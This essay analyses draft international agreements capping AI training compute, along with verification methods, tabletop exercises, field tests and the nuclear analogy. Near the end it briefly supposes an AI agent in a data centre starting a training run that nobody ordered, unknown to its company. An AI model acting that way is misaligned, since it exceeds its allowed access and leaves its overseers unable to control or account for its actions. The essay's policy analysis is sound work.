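The most promising use of AI models in arms control may be finding loopholes in a draft rule. A model told to evade the invented agreement between Blue and Red might propose splitting one large training run into two that each stay under the compute limit, or renting computers in a third country. The model doesn't have to think like a Red official to be useful here, because Blue's lawyers can check whether the draft forbids what it proposes. They would still need engineers to say whether a split run works, and people to judge whether Red would risk it.

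## Rehearsing an agreement on AI

Detailed drafts of an AI agreement have been available since 2025, so people can now search them for loopholes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the fullest one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop everyone from building AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to do it safely. Their draft has fifteen articles and is written like a real treaty, but they concede that the political will to sign it does not yet exist.

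### What the drafts would restrict

Scher and colleagues measure a training run by its total arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it started. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

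Any linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such groups.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Without this restriction, the cap would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

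Other proposals require less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and offers its own treaty without a specific threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that requires states only to declare large runs and let others monitor them, much like the agreement between Blue and Red in the invented crisis.

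| Proposal | Rule for large training runs | Main checks | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Inspectors on site, chip registers, intelligence, whistleblowers | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold set by AI safety institutes, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Records of chip sales, remote sensing, inspections | Not specified |
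| Daley | Advance declaration and monitoring, with no cap | Chip logs and inventories, managed access | Not specified |

The drafts disagree more about what to limit than about how to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking a state's claims about what its chips are doing and making sure it has no hidden chips. It describes six methods: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start the last three with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise think, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that inspectors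 could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, while most other methods need years of research.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during the notice period, and other states could still attack its AI projects afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap but recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. Finke worries that members could not leave before an outsider caught up with them, while Scher and colleagues worry that a member would leave in order to race.

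Finke also examined how eight earlier agreements end and found that none includes the conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. He would give an AI agreement a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. Companies would benefit from easy conditions and, as Finke points out, would try to meet them whether or not AI had become safer.

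### What anyone has tried

No published game or field trial appears to have tested any of these drafts. In Intelligence Rising, players wrote their own agreements. At least one informal tabletop exercise has used a scenario in which the American government leads an international pause, but that does not test a draft's individual articles.

In April 2025, a German research consortium held a day-and-a-half tabletop exercise on nuclear disarmament, which Yanikömer describes in *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*. Experts from international organisations, think tanks and research institutes simulated the disarmament of three fictional states under a regional treaty, with a new organisation to verify it. The description of *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment*, a 2026 session at the UN agency ITU, is therefore too strong in asserting that no method exists for rehearsing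 treaties and policies in the way that tabletop exercises rehearse a chain of command. An exercise on an AI agreement could keep the consortium's format and replace the warheads with data centres.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is the nearest thing to a field trial. It examines a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. At both sites, the activity visible from above did not always match what the companies had announced, which is useful evidence that outsiders can check a construction schedule. But nobody was trying to hide either building, and satellite images do not show what the chips inside are computing.

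### An anomaly in a data centre

Suppose Blue and Red have signed the draft by Scher and colleagues and are the only two members of its governing council, as the United States and China would be at first. Red has declared a data centre with 2,000 chips as powerful as H100s and says they only run existing models. A Blue inspector stationed there reports that 12 per cent of the past month's electricity does not match any logged work. If the chips run at about 40 per cent of their top speed and the missing electricity went into computing, the unexplained work is

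0.12 × 2,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is a quarter of the cap. If someone in Red was training a new model, the run was under the cap, but Red should have declared it and waited for approval. If someone was training an existing model further, the run was two and a half times the limit for that. If the cooling system is faulty, Red has done nothing wrong.

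#### What a game could reveal

In a game, the control team could tell Red's players privately that their intelligence service had borrowed the chips to translate intercepted phone calls. Red would have kept to the cap but would not want to say how it had used the chips.

Under the draft, Red has 36 hours to acknowledge Blue's concern and five days to explain. After that, Blue can ask the council to rule. But the council acts by consensus, so Red can apparently block a finding that it broke the agreement. It can also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues model these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's own council votes to stop it.

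A careful lawyer could find this gap without a game. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on verifying compliance for themselves, so the draft relies heavily on the two countries' intelligence agencies. The draft also lets any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation sabotage AI facilities or, as a last resort, use military force. The council reviews any such attack only afterwards, when Blue could block criticism of itself. Red is supposed to treat a measured attack as lawful and not retaliate.

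Playing out the scenario might show whether people would behave this way, which reading the draft will not. Organisers could see whether Blue waits the full five days, whether Red gives up its secret to save the agreement, and what Red's players do after Blue has sabotaged their data centre.

They could also see whether any player leaves the agreement. Red would lose its chips if it formally withdrew, so it might prefer to stay in the agreement and stop cooperating. Russia did roughly this in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, without withdrawing. A game that offered players only compliance or withdrawal would miss this option.

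Organisers could also vary who makes the accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied inspection rules in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors about half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such inspectors for AI because governments would find it harder to dismiss their reports as political. Past treaties show what governments agreed to rather than what worked, so this recommendation needs testing.

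They also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. To test this, one set of games could have a Blue official report the anomaly and the council vote on an inspection, while another could have a neutral inspector report it and a visit follow automatically. If Blue attacked much less often in the second set, that would be a good reason to change the draft.

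#### What only a field test could settle

In the game, the inspector notices the 12 per cent because the designers decided that she would. To learn whether a real inspector would notice, somebody would have to run undeclared training alongside ordinary work in a real data centre and count how often inspectors catch it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify a training run that a determined state is trying to disguise. They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. The host's engineers could try to defeat both methods.

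Hidden chips are harder to test for. A single cluster of sixteen H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about five years to reach the cap. Sixty such clusters, costing around $30 million, could reach it in a month if they worked together perfectly, but ordinary internet connections would slow them down, and the draft forbids linking them. The size of the slowdown is an engineering question, and methods for training across distant sites keep improving. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a paper on how far such methods threaten compute limits and what governments could do about it.

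False alarms matter too. Suppose Blue's satellites watch 1,000 buildings in Red that use enough electricity to hide a large cluster, but only one contains a cluster. If the analysts have a 90 per cent chance of spotting the real one and wrongly flag 3 per cent of the others, they will flag about 31 buildings, and each flag will have about a 3 per cent chance of being right. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors could not visit all 31 that year. If the analysts wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent instead, they would flag about four buildings, and inspectors could visit them all. Only tests can show which error rate is real.

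The same trial should record what inspectors learn beyond what they need for verification. In Field Test 34, inspectors caught more fake warheads with each increase in access, but they also learned more secrets. Daley thinks monitors in a data centre could work out how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its research. Better analysis software increases this risk because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

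He expects this to turn into a cycle. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians at home who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A field test can measure detection rates but cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but according to Daley neither number came from seismology.

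The drafts and plans differ on when to run such trials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts trial inspections in the fifth phase of its plan. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years to agree on its inspection model. Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Governments later wrote some of these methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley's order seems better because a company and a few engineers could begin testing in one building without a treaty.

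#### What neither can settle

Even a perfectly verified cap might limit the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues make this point about technical rules in general: inspectors can verify that a run stayed below some number of operations, but somebody else has to show that this limit keeps people safe.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *t* years a run at the cap would be worth

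10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

of today's operations. After two years, this is nine times as much. After a little over four years, it is a hundred times as much, so a legal run could produce what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The research ban is supposed to stop this, but small teams with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Models can also become more capable without a new training run, by spending more computing power on each answer.

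In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could speed up AI research much, so letting them keep running seemed safer. That assumption is already out of date, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The designers of a game would have to decide in advance how capable a model trained at the limit is, while inspectors in a field test would count operations. The draft's best answer is a separate article that lets its technical staff test models trained under the limit and propose lowering it. This helps only if the tests can detect a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it.

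### How far the nuclear comparison goes

These drafts often draw on nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons there. The comparison supports some parts of an agreement better than others.

Inspectors can count warheads, which the 1991 START treaty limited to 6,000 for each side, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so the drafts count chips instead, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, but only a few companies can make the best ones. The comparison therefore works fairly well for building new models but badly for existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download, and inspectors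 cannot recover those copies.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while companies build the most advanced AI. But governments have long inspected private firms, so this difference matters less than critics suggest. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and in 1998 it passed a law requiring its chemical companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Finding inspectors for AI companies may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

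A more serious difference is that an AI inspector might have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, and experts disagree about that. A chemical inspector can test for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A compute cap avoids the need to judge danger by counting operations.

The 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have changed so little, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI abilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. To allow for this, Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. An organiser could test this rule in an afternoon by telling players that a new training method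 had just made the threshold ten times too high.

The last difference, which has no nuclear precedent, is that an AI agent with access to a data centre might start a training run that nobody ordered. The company might not know, as in the Medicare breach. The draft makes each state responsible for what happens on its territory. That is a sensible legal rule, but it does not help Blue judge whether the unexplained electricity use is a hostile act or an accident that Red also wants to stop. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years' work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

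Hatz defends the comparison without claiming that the two technologies are alike. She finds that researchers use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to open ambitious ideas to discussion. The Baruch Plan is a useful failure to study. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. Other countries could raise the same objection to the draft by Scher and colleagues, because its two leaders, the United States and China, could amend it between themselves and the changes would bind every member. Organisers should therefore have someone play India or France.

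Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, so nuclear institutions are a poor model for governing it. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction, but a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no such reason to hold back.

Hatz's answer to the critics is only partly convincing. She argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but almost any comparison would be useful by that standard. Her review also includes only works that draw on nuclear history to recommend something for AI, so it cannot show that nuclear weapons are a better guide than, say, chemicals or aviation. The comparison seems most reliable for practical questions about verification, such as how inspectors and hosts behave when one side has secrets, and is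 least reliable as a reason to expect rival states to agree to limits.

### Who should run the games

In January 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress, in *Midway to Milliseconds*, to fund a permanent joint crisis simulation centre in the office of the head of the Pentagon. The centre would train and certify game designers, put the Pentagon's records into one digital database, set common rules for the armed services, and measure whether crisis games prepare senior leaders for wars involving AI.

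ARI's description of present practice is the best argument for the centre. The existing database is full of half-documented games, most designs are hard for others to repeat, and the hobbyists who built American military gaming are retiring. Better records alone would help with several problems historians and experimenters have had with earlier games. ARI's historical argument is weaker. ARI credits American wargames with preparing the navy for its victory at Midway, but the losing Japanese navy had gamed the battle too.

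ARI's own complaints about the department are also the best argument against its proposal. It says the department uses wargame funding to reinforce "comfortable assumptions about future wars" and that its bureaucracy keeps senior leaders away from the games. A new office in the same department could easily develop the same problems. ARI hopes civilian oversight and a place near the top of the department would prevent this, but it does not explain how the centre would protect a game whose result embarrassed the department's leaders.

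The centre's location in the Pentagon creates further problems for games about an agreement. ARI wants the centre to prepare leaders for war, so its designers would naturally start from a conflict and ask how to win it. They would probably also classify much of the work, making its conclusions harder for outsiders to check. A rehearsal of a compute cap needs people who rarely play in Pentagon games, including data-centre engineers, company lawyers, experienced inspectors and, if possible, Chinese officials, few of whom would want to rehearse at the Pentagon how their government might respond to an accusation of cheating.

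Defence officials still have to take part, because they would advise on any attack and some of the secrets in the data centres are theirs. But they don't have to be the hosts. The ITU session proposed a "simulation sandbox" open to several kinds of participants, and the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran show that a research institute can bring senior officials together outside a defence ministry. A different organisation could run the field tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a project to develop verification methods, including on-site inspections and remote sensing. The project's engineers could give game designers measured detection rates to replace invented ones.
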